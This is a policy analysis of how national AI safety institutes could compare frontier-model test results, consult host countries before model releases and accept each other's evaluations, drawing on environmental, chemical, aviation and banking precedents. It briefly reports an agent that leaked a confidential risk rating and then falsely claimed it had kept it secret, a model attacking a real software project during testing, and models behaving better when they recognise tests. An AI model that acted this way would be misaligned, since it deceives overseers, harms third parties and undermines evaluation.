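When testers raised the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, one model's score fell and another's hardly changed. This was probably because the second model had two further settings that limited its choice of words, so the same temperature was not equivalent for the two models. Published accounts disagree about which model was sensitive to temperature. Seah and colleagues identify it as Model E, while the summary on AISI's website calls it Model F.

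The teams also varied how much text the agent could process before it had to stop, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens produced almost no extra successes. This finding probably no longer holds. AISI has since found that higher limits raise success rates in cyber tasks, so two institutes that set different limits could now disagree about a frontier model even if the rest of their methods were the same.

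### Korea and Singapore build the same test twice

The most informative exercise so far, and one of the smallest, tested whether agents would leak data while doing ordinary office tasks. The Korean and Singaporean institutes chose 12 tasks, such as handling a refund or preparing files for a new employee. They used the same three models, all available through their developers' online interfaces, with the same scoring criteria, the same AI grader and ten runs of each task, but each institute built its own testing software.

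Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, give the results from both. On the six tasks that Korea designed, the agents met these shares of the criteria for doing the job correctly:

| Model | Singapore's test | Korea's test |
|---|---|---|
| A | 86.4% | 90.2% |
| B | 93.5% | 84.5% |
| C | 89.7% | 74.2% |

Model A ranked last in Singapore's tests and first in Korea's. The two countries' testing software differed in several ways that might explain this. Singapore simulated some office tools that Korea connected to live services. Singapore also stopped an agent after 60 steps, while Korea stopped it after 150 messages. One limit can't be converted to the other because a step may contain several messages.

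Some of the disagreement came from how Singapore counted unfinished runs. It excluded 17 of its 180 runs on these tasks because the agents had not finished within the limit, while Korea had no such runs. Singapore reported that Model C did everything correctly in 65% of its runs, and Korea reported 50%. If Singapore had counted the unfinished runs as failures, its figure would have been 57%, closing more than half of the gap.

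The two institutes did agree that Model B was the best at protecting data. On the tasks that Singapore designed, it met every safety criterion in all 60 of Singapore's runs and in 59 of Korea's 60. Different testers seem to find the same large differences between models, but they may disagree about small ones. A government should therefore trust a finding that two institutes reached with separate software more than a precise score from one institute.

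Grading also went much better than in 2025. Humans checked a tenth of the runs and agreed with the AI grader on 99.3% of the criteria in one set and 95.6% in the other. The tasks and models had changed, but the more specific wording of the criteria probably helped. For example, the institutes asked whether an email contained an API key (a kind of password for software) instead of whether it contained "sensitive information".

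The runs also showed that testers need the complete record, because an agent's closing report can be false. In one run, an agent recognised that it must not tell a customer about the shop's internal risk rating, told the customer anyway, and then reported that it had kept the rating secret.

### What an agreement would have to specify

NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance the network completed in July, sets out a shared method for tests that software can grade. It recommends that testers who want comparable results always grade in the same way, but they can vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. An agreement could call for each institute to do one run with common prompts and settings and another in which it tries to get the model's best performance. The cybersecurity teams in the third exercise similarly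 started from a common baseline.

A comparable report, like the summary a home state could send to host governments, would identify the exact version of the model and whether its safeguards were on. It would also name the company that ran the model, because some companies compress models to save money, which can weaken them without visible signs. NAAIMES suggests checking a few results against published scores, but an unreleased model has none, so the developer would have to give the testers its own scores on some shared tasks. The report should also describe what access the testers had and for how long.

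The report would then list the settings: the prompts, temperature and related controls, the tools, the limits on length and the number of attempts. It should also give the grading rules and how often humans agreed with an AI grader. NAAIMES also warns testers against adjusting their prompts on the same questions they use for the final score. If a team rewrites a prompt until the model does well on 40 tasks, its score on those tasks will overstate the model's ability. The team should set some tasks aside for the final score.

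Institutes also need each other's raw records of everything the model received and produced, along with the grader's decisions. In the pilot, these records let the teams trace the maths gap to their own software. The records should include unfinished and excluded runs. The report should give a margin of error, explain what it covers, and ideally show how far the score moved when the testers changed the prompt or the tools.

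Institutes can't publish everything about their tests. Canada's institute wants as much openness as possible about a test's purpose and method, but would withhold sensitive test questions and jailbreaks, according to UK AISI. In February, the members had not yet settled how much to share or how flexible a report template should be. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* records agreement that non-specialists should be able to understand the main findings. The simplest solution is probably to produce two versions, with complete records for institutes with clearance and a readable report for everyone else.

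The shared method doesn't cover attacks on safeguards, the behaviour of agents or how much a model helps a human attacker, all of which a government would want to know about a frontier model. It also gives no advice on interpreting the results. The network plans to work on agents next. Until it does, two governments could both follow the method and still have no agreed way to compare their most important tests.

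Testing institutes can't wait for a new model before comparing their results, because they may get only days with it before release. In the 2024 pilot, teams met weekly through October and November to reconcile results, even though the questions were easy and the model was public. Institutes could test the same public model every few months, each with its own software. If Britain's scores on that model were usually five points below Japan's, both would expect a similar gap on an unreleased one. Institutes should keep their software separate even if sharing it would be cheaper. Singapore's code produced a wrong score in 2024, and a team using a copy would have got the same score and had no reason to doubt it.

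## Duties to notify and consult other countries before release

Host states have seen new models early only when the developer and, in practice, its home government agreed. A legal duty to warn and consult host states would be more dependable. States already owe each other such a duty when a factory or dam in one country could do serious damage in another. That duty probably does not cover the release of an AI model, but governments could use its procedures in an agreement that does.

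### The rule against harming other countries

The leading case concerned a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged crops and timber in Washington State. The United States complained, and the two governments went to arbitration. According to the summary on InforMEA, a UN portal on environmental law, the tribunal ordered Canada to pay $78,000 in 1938 for damage done between 1932 and 1937. In 1941 it ruled that no state may use its territory, or let anyone else use it, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. Canada was held responsible even though a private company owned the smelter.

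Lawyers have since extended this "no-harm rule" well beyond fumes. It requires a state to act with due diligence, which means taking the care expected of a good government, and more care where the danger is greater. A government that regulates a chemical plant properly has done its duty even if the plant explodes. A state can breach the duty even if no significant harm is proved, as Costa Rica did when it built a road along the San Juan River without first assessing the risk to Nicaragua.

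The clearest modern case on the duty to notify neighbouring countries concerns two pulp mills that Uruguay authorised on the river it shares with Argentina. Under a 1975 treaty, Uruguay had to tell a joint river commission about the plans before approving them. The commission then had up to 30 days to decide whether the mills might cause significant damage. If so, Uruguay had to notify Argentina, and the two countries had 180 days to negotiate. Uruguay issued the first permits without telling the commission, and sent Argentina the environmental assessments only afterwards. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform and negotiate, but by eleven to three that it had not broken its duties to protect the river. The one mill that had been built had been running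 for more than two years by the time of the judgment, and it stayed open.

The International Court of Justice also found that, even without a treaty like the one between Argentina and Uruguay, general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment before an industrial project that may do significant harm across a border, in particular to a shared resource. Each state decides what its assessments contain. The project's effects must also be monitored for as long as it operates.

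The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers that drafts and codifies international law, gives the fullest statement of these duties in its *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001). Under the articles, the home state must require official permission for any activity that risks significant harm abroad, and for any major change to such an activity. It must base its decision on an assessment of the possible harm. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm abroad, the home state must send the assessment and the technical information behind it to the countries likely to be affected, then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. Any of these countries can ask for consultations.

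In the consultations, the two states look for a fair balance of interests. They consider how likely the harm is, how much the activity is worth to the home state, and what prevention would cost. They also consider the standards the host state applies to similar activities of its own. A host state that lets its own companies release untested models would therefore have a weak case against an American company that does the same.

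The articles are not a treaty, and the UN General Assembly only took note of them. Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, writes that their main duties have since become customary law, the unwritten law that states create by following a practice and accepting it as binding. He was the Commission's rapporteur for the articles, so he is not a neutral judge of their success, but court decisions support him on due diligence, risk assessment and cooperation. The case for treating details such as the six-month wait as custom is much weaker.

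### Why a duty to consult is not a veto

In the 1950s, France wanted to dam Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, and send its water into another valley to generate electricity. The water naturally flowed into Spain, where 18,000 farmers depended on the river it fed. According to the Arbitral Tribunal's *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), France at first planned to return only as much water as Spanish users needed. Spain asked France to wait until a joint commission of engineers had met, and France then switched to a plan that would return all the water through a tunnel. Spain still insisted that France needed its agreement to start. In November 1955, the French delegation gave a new joint commission three months to find a solution, after which France would consider itself free to act within its rights.

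The tribunal decided for France. It reasoned that requiring Spain's agreement would let Spain stop a French project on French soil for any reason, a power the tribunal called a "right of veto". It would accept such a limit on a state's sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence, and it found none in the treaties between the two countries or in customary international law.

France still had to consult Spain in good faith. The Arbitral Tribunal's examples of bad faith included breaking off talks without justification, causing abnormal delays, ignoring agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests. France also had to take account of every Spanish interest the project might affect, even those Spain had no legal right to protect.

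If the United States had a duty like this towards Japan, it could not notify Japan the night before a release and ignore the reply. It could comply by hearing Japan's objections, getting the developer to fix a safeguard that failed in Japanese, and explaining why it refused a request for a three-month delay. Japan could not stop the release, but it would have gained a fixed safeguard from the talks, much as Spain gained a better plan for the water. Spain had some advantages that Japan would lack, including an 1866 treaty and a permanent border commission.

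### Does this law cover the release of a model?

The 2001 articles apply only to activities that risk harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The Commission chose these words to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policy, so a Kenyan call centre that lost its business to an American model would have no claim. A failed water supply is physical harm, but the Commission also wanted the harm to flow from the physical nature of the activity itself. In its example, an accidental explosion is a consequence of stockpiling weapons, because the weapons are explosive, but their use in a war is not, because someone has to decide to use them.

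Most of the harm that testers worry about resembles the use of stockpiled weapons in a war. If a terrorist uses a model to make a pathogen, the terrorist's decision comes between the release and the deaths. An agent that attacks a water plant without being asked is more like an accidental explosion of the stockpile. That risk is not purely speculative, since Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during AISI's test in July. But the Commission's commentary requires an activity to have a "physical quality", and the release of a model, which is software, meets that requirement only on a very broad reading.

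Pemmaraju suggests that parts of the duties may apply to cyberattacks, citing the legal scholar Akiko Takano, who compares cyberattacks with environmental harm. But he accepts that risks unrelated to an activity's physical consequences need "treatment on a different basis". The articles therefore offer useful procedures for AI but little basis for existing obligations.

The number of affected countries is more of a practical problem than a legal one. A model released on the internet can affect nearly every country in the world, far more than the handful that usually share a river. The United States would find it hard to hold separate talks with 190 governments, but the articles set no limit on the number of affected states, and the Commission suggested that information concerning many of them could go through an international organisation. In July 2025, the International Court of Justice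 gave an advisory opinion on climate change, which also affects everyone. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, reports that in the Court's view the duty to prevent harm is "not confined to instances of direct cross-border harm". The opinion isn't binding and deals with the environment, but it makes it harder to argue that a state has no duty to other countries because the risk it creates is global.

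It also makes little difference that the developer is a private company, since private companies ran the Trail smelter and the Uruguayan mill. According to the International Law Commission, a state does not have to take part in running such an activity, but it must regulate it and apply its rules. The harder problem is that the US government doesn't license model releases. Its 30-day review is voluntary, so there is no official decision for a foreign government to be consulted about. If the Commission's articles did apply, the US could not use its lack of a licensing law as an excuse, because that lack would itself breach them.

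### The argument from due diligence

A host state could instead rely on the broader duty behind the articles. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, and the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible because it knew about the mines and gave no warning. The Court said that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. It did not limit this duty to pollution or any other particular kind of harm.

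An older case is closer to AI. During the American Civil War, private British shipyards built warships for the Confederacy, including the *Alabama*, which destroyed Union merchant ships around the world. The United States argued that Britain should have stopped the ships from leaving, and in 1872 an arbitral tribunal ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million. The tribunal also criticised Britain for relying on its existing legal powers, when it should have changed the law if those powers were too weak. The United States has therefore already won a case against a country that let a private firm build something dangerous for others to use. However, the ruling was based on the special duties of neutral countries in wartime, and the ships were built for war, whereas most people use frontier models for everyday tasks such as working on spreadsheets.

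Applied to AI, the argument is that the United States has authority over the Californian company, knows or should know from testing that its model could do serious harm abroad, and can reduce the risk. It should therefore take reasonable steps, including assessing the danger and warning exposed countries. According to Just Security, international law "arguably" requires states to take care when they allow AI agents to be developed and deployed in their territory. *Handle with Care* (Coco and Dias, 2023) also discusses due diligence as a source of obligations for AI.

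A government couldn't escape this duty by refusing to test. Under the articles, a state must take steps to find out which activities are dangerous, and the standard is what a properly informed observer would have known. Scientific uncertainty isn't a complete excuse either. In a 2011 advisory opinion on seabed mining, a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea said that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards plausible signs of risk because the evidence is still insufficient.

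The main objection is that knowing a model is good at hacking is very different from knowing about an attack. Albania knew there were mines in a particular channel, whereas the US government knows that a model could help some of its millions of users attack some of the world's networks. A programming course could also help people do this, though to a lesser degree. States also don't behave as if they had such a duty. No government is known to have claimed that another broke international law by allowing the release of a model without consulting it, and customary law can't develop without state practice.

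The case for a duty to notify is strongest when the danger is specific. If American testers found that a model could reliably break into the control systems of German water plants, and the US government said nothing before the release, Germany would have a serious complaint. There is also a reasonable case for a duty to assess models with such abilities. A duty to consult every host state before every frontier release isn't yet law, and governments that want one will have to agree on it. They have good reason to try, because a country harmed by a foreign model can't count on compensation. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, expects cross-border harm from AI to become more frequent and severe, while it remains unsettled who would be liable and what remedies victims would have.

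### Three treaties and who decides under each

Environmental treaties already contain detailed procedures for warning other countries. The Espoo Convention of 1991 covers large projects such as refineries, power stations and motorways, mostly in Europe. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998 covers trade in dangerous chemicals, and the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers living modified organisms, such as genetically modified seeds. Germany is a party to all three, and Kenya and Japan to the last two. The United States is a party to none of them, which suggests that a similar treaty on AI would be hard to get through the Senate.

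Under the Espoo Convention, the home state notifies its neighbours when a listed project is likely to do significant harm across the border. The notice describes the project and the decision the home state may take, gives the known information about effects abroad, and sets a reasonable time for a reply. If a neighbour wants to take part, the home state sends it the full assessment, which must cover alternatives, ways to reduce the harm, and gaps in knowledge. The public in the affected area can also comment. The two governments then discuss the project, and the home state makes its decision, taking due account of the comments and discussions. It must send the neighbour the decision and its reasons.

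Espoo also lets a neighbour go to an expert inquiry commission if the home state denies that its project is likely to cause significant harm. Romania did this over a shipping canal that Ukraine was digging through the Danube delta, and in 2006 the experts unanimously concluded that significant harm was likely. Without this procedure, a home state could avoid consulting anyone by concluding that its own project was safe.

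The Rotterdam Convention gives more power to the importing country. When countries in at least two regions have banned or severely restricted a chemical, a committee of experts reviews it, and the convention's member countries decide by consensus whether to add it to a list. Once a chemical is listed, each country has nine months to say whether it will accept imports, refuse them, or accept them on conditions. A country that refuses must also stop making the chemical for its own use and refuse it from every other source, so it can't use the procedure to protect its own industry. Exporting countries must make sure that their companies follow importing countries' decisions.

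Members of the Rotterdam Convention decide together which chemicals its procedure covers, and each importing country then decides whether to accept them. Agreeing on the list is often the harder step because it requires consensus. A few countries have kept chrysotile asbestos off the list since 2006, although the convention's experts recommended adding it. If an AI treaty listed models by consensus, a country could block every listing of its own companies' models, and even without disputes the list would always be several models behind.

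Under the Cartagena Protocol, the importing country decides case by case. For example, a German company that wants to send genetically modified maize to Kenya for planting for the first time must notify the Kenyan authorities and describe the maize and its risks. Kenya has 90 days to acknowledge the notice. Within 270 days of receiving it, Kenya must approve the import (with or without conditions), prohibit it, ask for more information, or extend the deadline. Time spent waiting for information Kenya has requested does not count toward the 270 days. Kenya must give reasons unless it approves the import unconditionally. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain, and a failure to respond does not count as consent.

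Cartagena deals with only part of the problem, although it seems the most attractive of the three for a host state. Modified maize can't affect Kenyan fields until someone brings it to the region. If Kenya refused to admit an AI model, Kenyan fraudsters would find it harder to use, but a fraudster in California could still use it against Kenyan banks. To reduce that danger, Kenya needs some influence over the release, which the home state controls. Espoo is therefore the better precedent for attacks from abroad. Cartagena suits harm from use inside the country, such as bad medical advice in Swahili, but host states can already ban a product on their own territory.

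The most useful idea in the Rotterdam Convention is that exporting countries enforce an importing country's decision on whether to accept a chemical. Under a similar rule for AI, if Kenya refused a model, the US government would have to make the Californian company offering it block Kenyan users. The company could do this easily for a model on its own servers, although some users would get around the block. Kenya couldn't enforce the refusal itself by fining a company with no assets there.

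### A release under a consultation clause

No agreement on AI contains a consultation clause like the one in the Espoo Convention. Suppose the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya adopted one, and the Californian company wanted to release a new model on 31 March. The names and figures in this example are invented, but most of the steps come from the 2001 articles and the three treaties.

The duty to notify should depend on test results, because a rule based on a model's size would soon be out of date. The clause could cover any model that, with its safeguards off, scores much higher on agreed tests of dangerous abilities than any publicly available model. For example, if a company's new model completed 55 of 100 practice cyberattacks and the best public model completed 35, the clause would apply. A later version would need a new notice only if it made another such jump or the company weakened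 its safeguards.

The home state shouldn't be the only judge of whether the trigger has been met. Under Article 11 of the 2001 articles, a country that has received no notice can request one if it documents the reasons for its concern. Japan, for example, might cite its own tests of the company's previous model. The home state must then send the notice or explain in writing why it won't, and the other country can insist on talks.

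On 1 March, the US government sends the notice. It includes a summary of test results like the one a facilitating home state would send, and the company's plans for when, where and how to release the model. It also gives the kinds of harm the results suggest, the measures the company plans to take, and the deadline for replies. American agencies may still be running their own tests, so the government sends later results as they arrive, which the Commission's commentary on Article 8 also requires.

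The notice is sensitive because it could help attackers, and even the release date could move share prices. Article 14 of the International Law Commission's articles on preventing transboundary harm lets the home state withhold industrial secrets and information vital to its security, but the state must still share as much as it can, including a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. As with joint test reports, cleared testing institutes could get a full version of the notice and other offices a plain one. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a company can't claim confidentiality for the summary of its risk assessment, which is a useful safeguard against excessive secrecy. The public could get a similar summary on the day of release.

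Host states have until 15 March to reply. If they don't, the release can go ahead. The Cartagena Protocol has the opposite rule. Allowing release without a reply is hard on governments with few experts, but without it one overworked office could hold up a release everywhere. Kenya replies on 12 March that nobody has tested the safeguards in Swahili. It asks for such a test, a warning to its mobile-money companies about the kinds of flaws the model finds, and a three-month delay to the release in Kenya.

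The talks run until 25 March. All the host states meet the US government and the company together, because separate talks with each would take too long. The company tests the model on 300 harmful requests from Kenya, and it refuses 97% of them in English but only 81% in Swahili. After the company improves the filter, the model refuses 94% of a new set of requests in Swahili. The mobile-money companies get their warning. The US government rejects the three-month delay because criminals elsewhere could still use the model against Kenyan companies, while those companies could not use it to find their own flaws.

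On 28 March, the US government sends each host state its decision in writing. It explains what the company changed in response to the requests and why the government rejected the rest. The release goes ahead on 31 March. Kenya can still forbid use of the model on its territory, and its testers can ask for new talks if they find something serious after the release.

All this depends on the US government being able, by law or by contract, to make the company delay release. Otherwise the government would be consulting other countries about a decision that belonged to the company.

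Finally, the clause needs an exception for emergencies, and the UN's 1997 convention on shared rivers has a good one. It lets a state go ahead immediately with works of the utmost urgency, for instance to protect public safety, but the state must formally declare the urgency without delay, send the other states the relevant information, and promptly consult any that ask.

A similar exception would have allowed Commerce's order against Anthropic on the evening of 12 June, but the US government would have had to notify its partners that night and start talks within, say, three days. The clause could also make emergency measures lapse after 14 days unless the government renewed them and gave its reasons. Commerce would then have had to justify in writing keeping the order in force for the last four of its 18 days.

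### Thirty days, six months or 270 days

The example allows 30 days from notice to release. The 2001 articles would give host states up to six months to reply, and Cartagena would give them 270 days. More time allows for better tests, but other models keep improving in the meantime. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the "time horizon" of frontier models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The best public models had reached about 27 hours on METR's tasks, which are mostly software work.

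At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/3.6) in *t* months, or about 3.2 in six months.

| Waiting period | Growth of the frontier | A 27-hour time horizon becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 33 hours |
| Six months | 3.2 times | 86 hours |
| 270 days | 5.5 times | 149 hours |

A model's abilities don't change during the waiting period, but the table shows how quickly its comparison with other models goes out of date. Even if a notice correctly calls a model the most capable in the world, the best models six months later could handle tasks about three times as long. Holding it back would then protect people much less, because attackers could use a better model. This assumes that other developers don't have to wait. If they all waited six months, public models would always be six months behind those in the laboratories, and comparisons between public models would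 go out of date no faster than they do now.

The trend used in this calculation may also not last, and it is weak evidence about biology, where a dangerous ability may not improve at the same rate as programming. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a government might reasonably want much longer than 30 days.

For most models, though, six months is too long. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. If it had sent out a notice that day and waited six months, the model would have come out on 9 December. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November, so host states would still have been discussing a model that already had two successors. The Cartagena Protocol's period is even longer, but it is workable because a plant changes little from one year to the next, so a biosafety office can study it for a whole growing season.

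Thirty days is short, especially for Kenya, and it works only if host states have cleared testers and prepared their tests in advance. But host states could keep testing after the release. Under Article 12 of the 2001 articles, both sides keep exchanging information while an activity continues, and in *Pulp Mills* the Court required monitoring throughout a project's life. A clause could give host states 30 days before the release and five months after it to finish their tests, with a right to new talks if they find a serious danger. If the model runs on the company's own servers, the company could still add a safeguard or withdraw the model in the fifth month.

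## Accepting another country's test results

A Kenyan institute that gets thirty days with a new model could spend most of them repeating tests that CAISI has already run. If it accepted the American results, it could use that time to test how the model handles Swahili and mobile money. No government is known to have agreed to accept another's tests of frontier models. But regulators of chemicals, software, aircraft and banks have relied on each other's work for decades, and their experience includes two disasters.

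### Data, conclusions and approvals

A government can accept another country's test data, the conclusion drawn from that data, or the decision to approve a model's release. For example, if CAISI sends a model 1,000 requests for help with fraud and the model helps with 30 of them, the 3% rate is test data. CAISI might then conclude that the safeguards against fraud are adequate, and the US government might approve the model's release.

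If Kenya accepts the data, it gives up only the right to have that test repeated. It has to trust that CAISI ran the test properly and reported the results honestly. It can still ask for other tests, and it may decide that 3% is too high in a country where people pay for so much by phone.

If Kenya accepted the conclusion, it would give up that judgement too. Calling something "adequate" involves deciding how much fraud is tolerable, and CAISI would have decided that with American banks in mind. Kenya would still decide what to do about the model, for example whether its own banks may use it.

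A country that accepts another country's approval of a model, as well as its test results, gives up the decision on whether the model can be sold. If Kenya accepted US approvals, a model would go on sale there because the US government had cleared it. Even if Kenya kept a right to withdraw the model later, Kenyans would already be using it. This is hypothetical for now, because US government reviews of models are voluntary and don't produce an approval that another country could accept.

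### Chemicals: shared data, separate decisions

The best model for sharing data comes from the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries. Under its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981), if a laboratory in one member country tests a chemical by the agreed methods, every other member must accept the data. The OECD's *Council Acts on Mutual Acceptance of Data* explains that such decisions legally bind all members that don't abstain when the organisation adopts them. Each government still chooses which tests to require and how to interpret the results. The EU, for example, withdrew the weedkiller atrazine in 2004 because it kept turning up in groundwater, while American farmers still use it.

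The system has two sets of rules. More than 160 test guidelines describe how to carry out particular tests, and the principles of Good Laboratory Practice cover how laboratories plan, record and store their work. Under these principles, one named person takes responsibility for each study and approves a written plan. The laboratory records any departure from the plan and keeps the original observations, and staff who didn't work on the study check that it followed the rules. A Japanese official who doubts a figure in a Brazilian report can therefore have someone trace it back to the original observations.

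Each country inspects its own laboratories, and every ten years a team of foreign inspectors evaluates its inspections, according to the OECD's *International Regulatory Co-operation in Competition Law and Chemical Safety*. A government with good reason can also ask another about a particular laboratory. Companies can report a country that rejects a valid study.

Testing one new pesticide ingredient costs about 21.5 million euros. The OECD estimated from industry surveys that, without the system, a second country would refuse 35% of the data on new pesticides and 30% of the data on industrial chemicals because its methods differed. The system's estimated net saving is about 309 million euros a year, and it costs around 8 million a year to run. Companies that benefit from the system supplied many of these figures, but even if they exaggerated the savings tenfold, it would still save more than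 it costs to run. Seven countries outside the OECD have also joined, including India, Brazil and South Africa, so Kenya wouldn't have to be rich to take part in something similar.

Testing institutes could adopt much of Good Laboratory Practice unchanged. It calls for the kind of records that institutes have needed to explain differences between their scores. The methods used to test chemicals are harder to copy, because a hacking test can become too easy for new models within months, while a rat reacts to a pesticide much as it did in 1981. AI models, unlike rats, can also behave better when they recognise that they are being tested. The OECD has changed its test guidelines almost every year, which is quick for an international organisation but too slow for frontier models.

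### Software: certificates with a ceiling

Governments already use a standard called the Common Criteria to accept each other's conclusions about the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. A licensed laboratory examines whether a product meets written security requirements, and a national body checks the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. The other participating countries then recognise the certificate, though nobody has to buy the product.

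Only some members of the Common Criteria arrangement issue certificates. Common Criteria India's *International Partners* calls these members "authorizing" participants and calls the others, which agree to recognise certificates but don't issue them, "consuming" participants. When Cyprus joined as a consuming participant in August 2025, the arrangement had 36 participants, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. A similar arrangement for AI could admit countries with no testing institute, so Kenya could join quickly and cheaply. But Kenya would then rely entirely on other countries' test results and produce none for them to use.

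Members check each other's competence. Under the Common Criteria (2004) procedures, a team from other countries reads a national body's documents and then visits it for two weeks. The team reviews at least two real evaluations and can interview the people who did them. This approach would suit AI testing institutes well, because documents alone don't show whether an institute's staff can find a jailbreak.

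Members of the Common Criteria agreement recognise each other's certificates only up to a certain level of assurance. The Common Criteria have seven levels, from a basic check to a mathematical analysis of the design. Members recognised certificates up to level 4 until 2014, when they lowered the general limit to level 2, with an exception for products that laboratories evaluate against a detailed profile the members have written together. The United States in particular had argued that evaluations at higher levels depended too much on who did them. If a German laboratory now evaluates a product to a higher standard, other members recognise the result only up to the limit, according to *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, a page from BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency. A smaller group of European countries has recognised higher levels for products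 such as smart cards, where its laboratories have long experience.

Members can also refuse a certificate if recognising it would conflict with national law or an official obligation, according to an earlier text of the Common Criteria arrangement.

Governments could use the same kind of ceiling for AI. They might accept each other's conclusions about simple matters, such as whether a known jailbreak still works, but not about whether a model is hiding an ability from its testers. They could raise the ceiling as tests improve, and could also lower it, as happened with software, without ending the arrangement.

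### Aircraft and the 737 MAX

Aviation regulators come closest to accepting another country's approval. An American-registered airliner can land in Frankfurt on its American certificate if the certificate meets international minimum standards. A German airline that wants to buy a new type of Boeing needs the EU's aviation authority, EASA, to approve the design. Under an agreement in force since 2011, EASA relies on most of the work of its American counterpart, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and examines only selected parts, such as new technology. It accepts many American approvals of minor changes without review. The FAA does the same for Airbus designs.

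The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA soon accepted the certification. The aircraft had a new flight-control program, MCAS, that could push the nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. In October 2018 a false reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the crash killed all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019 the same failure led to the crash of an Ethiopian Airlines flight to Nairobi, which killed 157 people, including 32 Kenyans.

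The FAA had delegated much of the safety assessment to Boeing's own employees. Experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities later found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently. By relying on the FAA, Europe had also relied on Boeing. A host state that accepts CAISI's conclusions could end up in the same position, because CAISI is a small office with a few weeks to test a model and will be tempted to use the developer's results. CAISI's report should therefore show which results came from its own tests.

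After the second 737 MAX crash, host authorities stopped waiting for the FAA. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and EASA did so on 12 March 2019. The FAA said on 12 March that it saw no reason to ground the aircraft, but did so the following day. EASA then did its own review of the design, which covered more than MCAS, and had its own pilots fly the modified aircraft. The FAA cleared the 737 MAX in November 2020, and EASA cleared it two months later. Unlike the FAA, EASA allowed pilots to silence a false stall warning and barred airlines from using the autopilot for certain high-precision landings. Chinese airlines didn't carry passengers on the aircraft again until January 2023.

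The aviation safety agreement between the EU and the United States survived the 737 MAX crashes, but EASA, the EU's regulator, now examines Boeing's designs more closely. It can do this because it certifies Airbus and has hundreds of engineers who understand airliners. Without them, it could have grounded the 737 MAX but not worked out what was wrong with it. Accepting another country's test results is much safer for a host state that could do the testing itself, or has an ally that could.

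### Banks and BCCI

An aircraft design changes slowly after approval. A bank can become unsound in a few months, so bank supervisors share the work for as long as the bank operates. A frontier model is more like a bank in how quickly it can change, since its developer may revise the safeguards every few weeks.

How much a host supervisor relies on the home country depends on the bank's legal form. A subsidiary is a separate local company, which the host licenses and supervises. A branch is part of the foreign parent, so the host depends heavily on the parent's home supervisor. A hosted model is like a branch because its most important parts are on a server in California.

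A large international bank's home supervisor chairs a "college" of supervisors from the main host countries. The members exchange information about the bank's finances and risks, coordinate inspections and prepare for a crisis. They usually keep their own legal powers, although inside the EU they must try to agree on how much capital a cross-border bank needs.

A college of supervisors failed badly in the case of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International (BCCI). The bank had its holding company in Luxembourg, its main subsidiaries in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and its real headquarters in London. It operated in about 70 countries, and no supervisor was responsible for all of it. Luxembourg formally supervised the parent, but almost none of the bank's business was there. Several countries formed a college in the late 1980s so they could share what they knew, but no member was responsible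 for finding out the rest. Meanwhile, BCCI was hiding huge losses by moving money between its companies. Supervisors in several countries shut it down together on 5 July 1991, leaving depositors with a shortfall of roughly 10 billion dollars.

The host authorities responded by setting conditions for foreign supervisors. A US law of December 1991 required any foreign bank opening a branch to have a home supervisor that oversaw the whole bank. In 1992 the Basel Committee, which brings together bank supervisors from the main financial centres, agreed on minimum standards under which a capable home authority should supervise each international bank as a whole, and both the home and host authorities should consent before the bank opens an office abroad. A host authority that finds the home authority falls short of these standards can restrict the bank or keep it out.

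Governments could set up a college for each large AI developer. CAISI would chair the Californian company's college, with AISI, the EU AI Office and the Japanese and Kenyan institutes as members. They would share incidents, new jailbreaks and changes to the safeguards, and divide up the tests. Given the BCCI case, the rules should also name one institute to track every version the developer has released anywhere, because each institute could otherwise assume that another was doing it.

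Small host states might still get little from this. A bank's subsidiary can be a tiny part of its parent but the largest bank in the host country, and supervisory colleges often give such hosts less information than the main members get. Kenya would be in the same position if its hospitals came to depend on a model whose developer earned almost nothing there.

### What Article 39 of the EU AI Act allows

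Under Article 39 of the EU AI Act, an organisation in a country outside the EU may do the work of a "notified body", an assessor that a member state has authorised to check products before they are sold. The EU must have an agreement with that country, and the organisation must meet the Act's requirements for notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance.

A qualifying laboratory in Tokyo would apply the EU's rules, not Japan's. The EU would accept the laboratory's conclusion but keep control of the standard, which is a smaller concession than accepting a Japanese approval under Japanese law.

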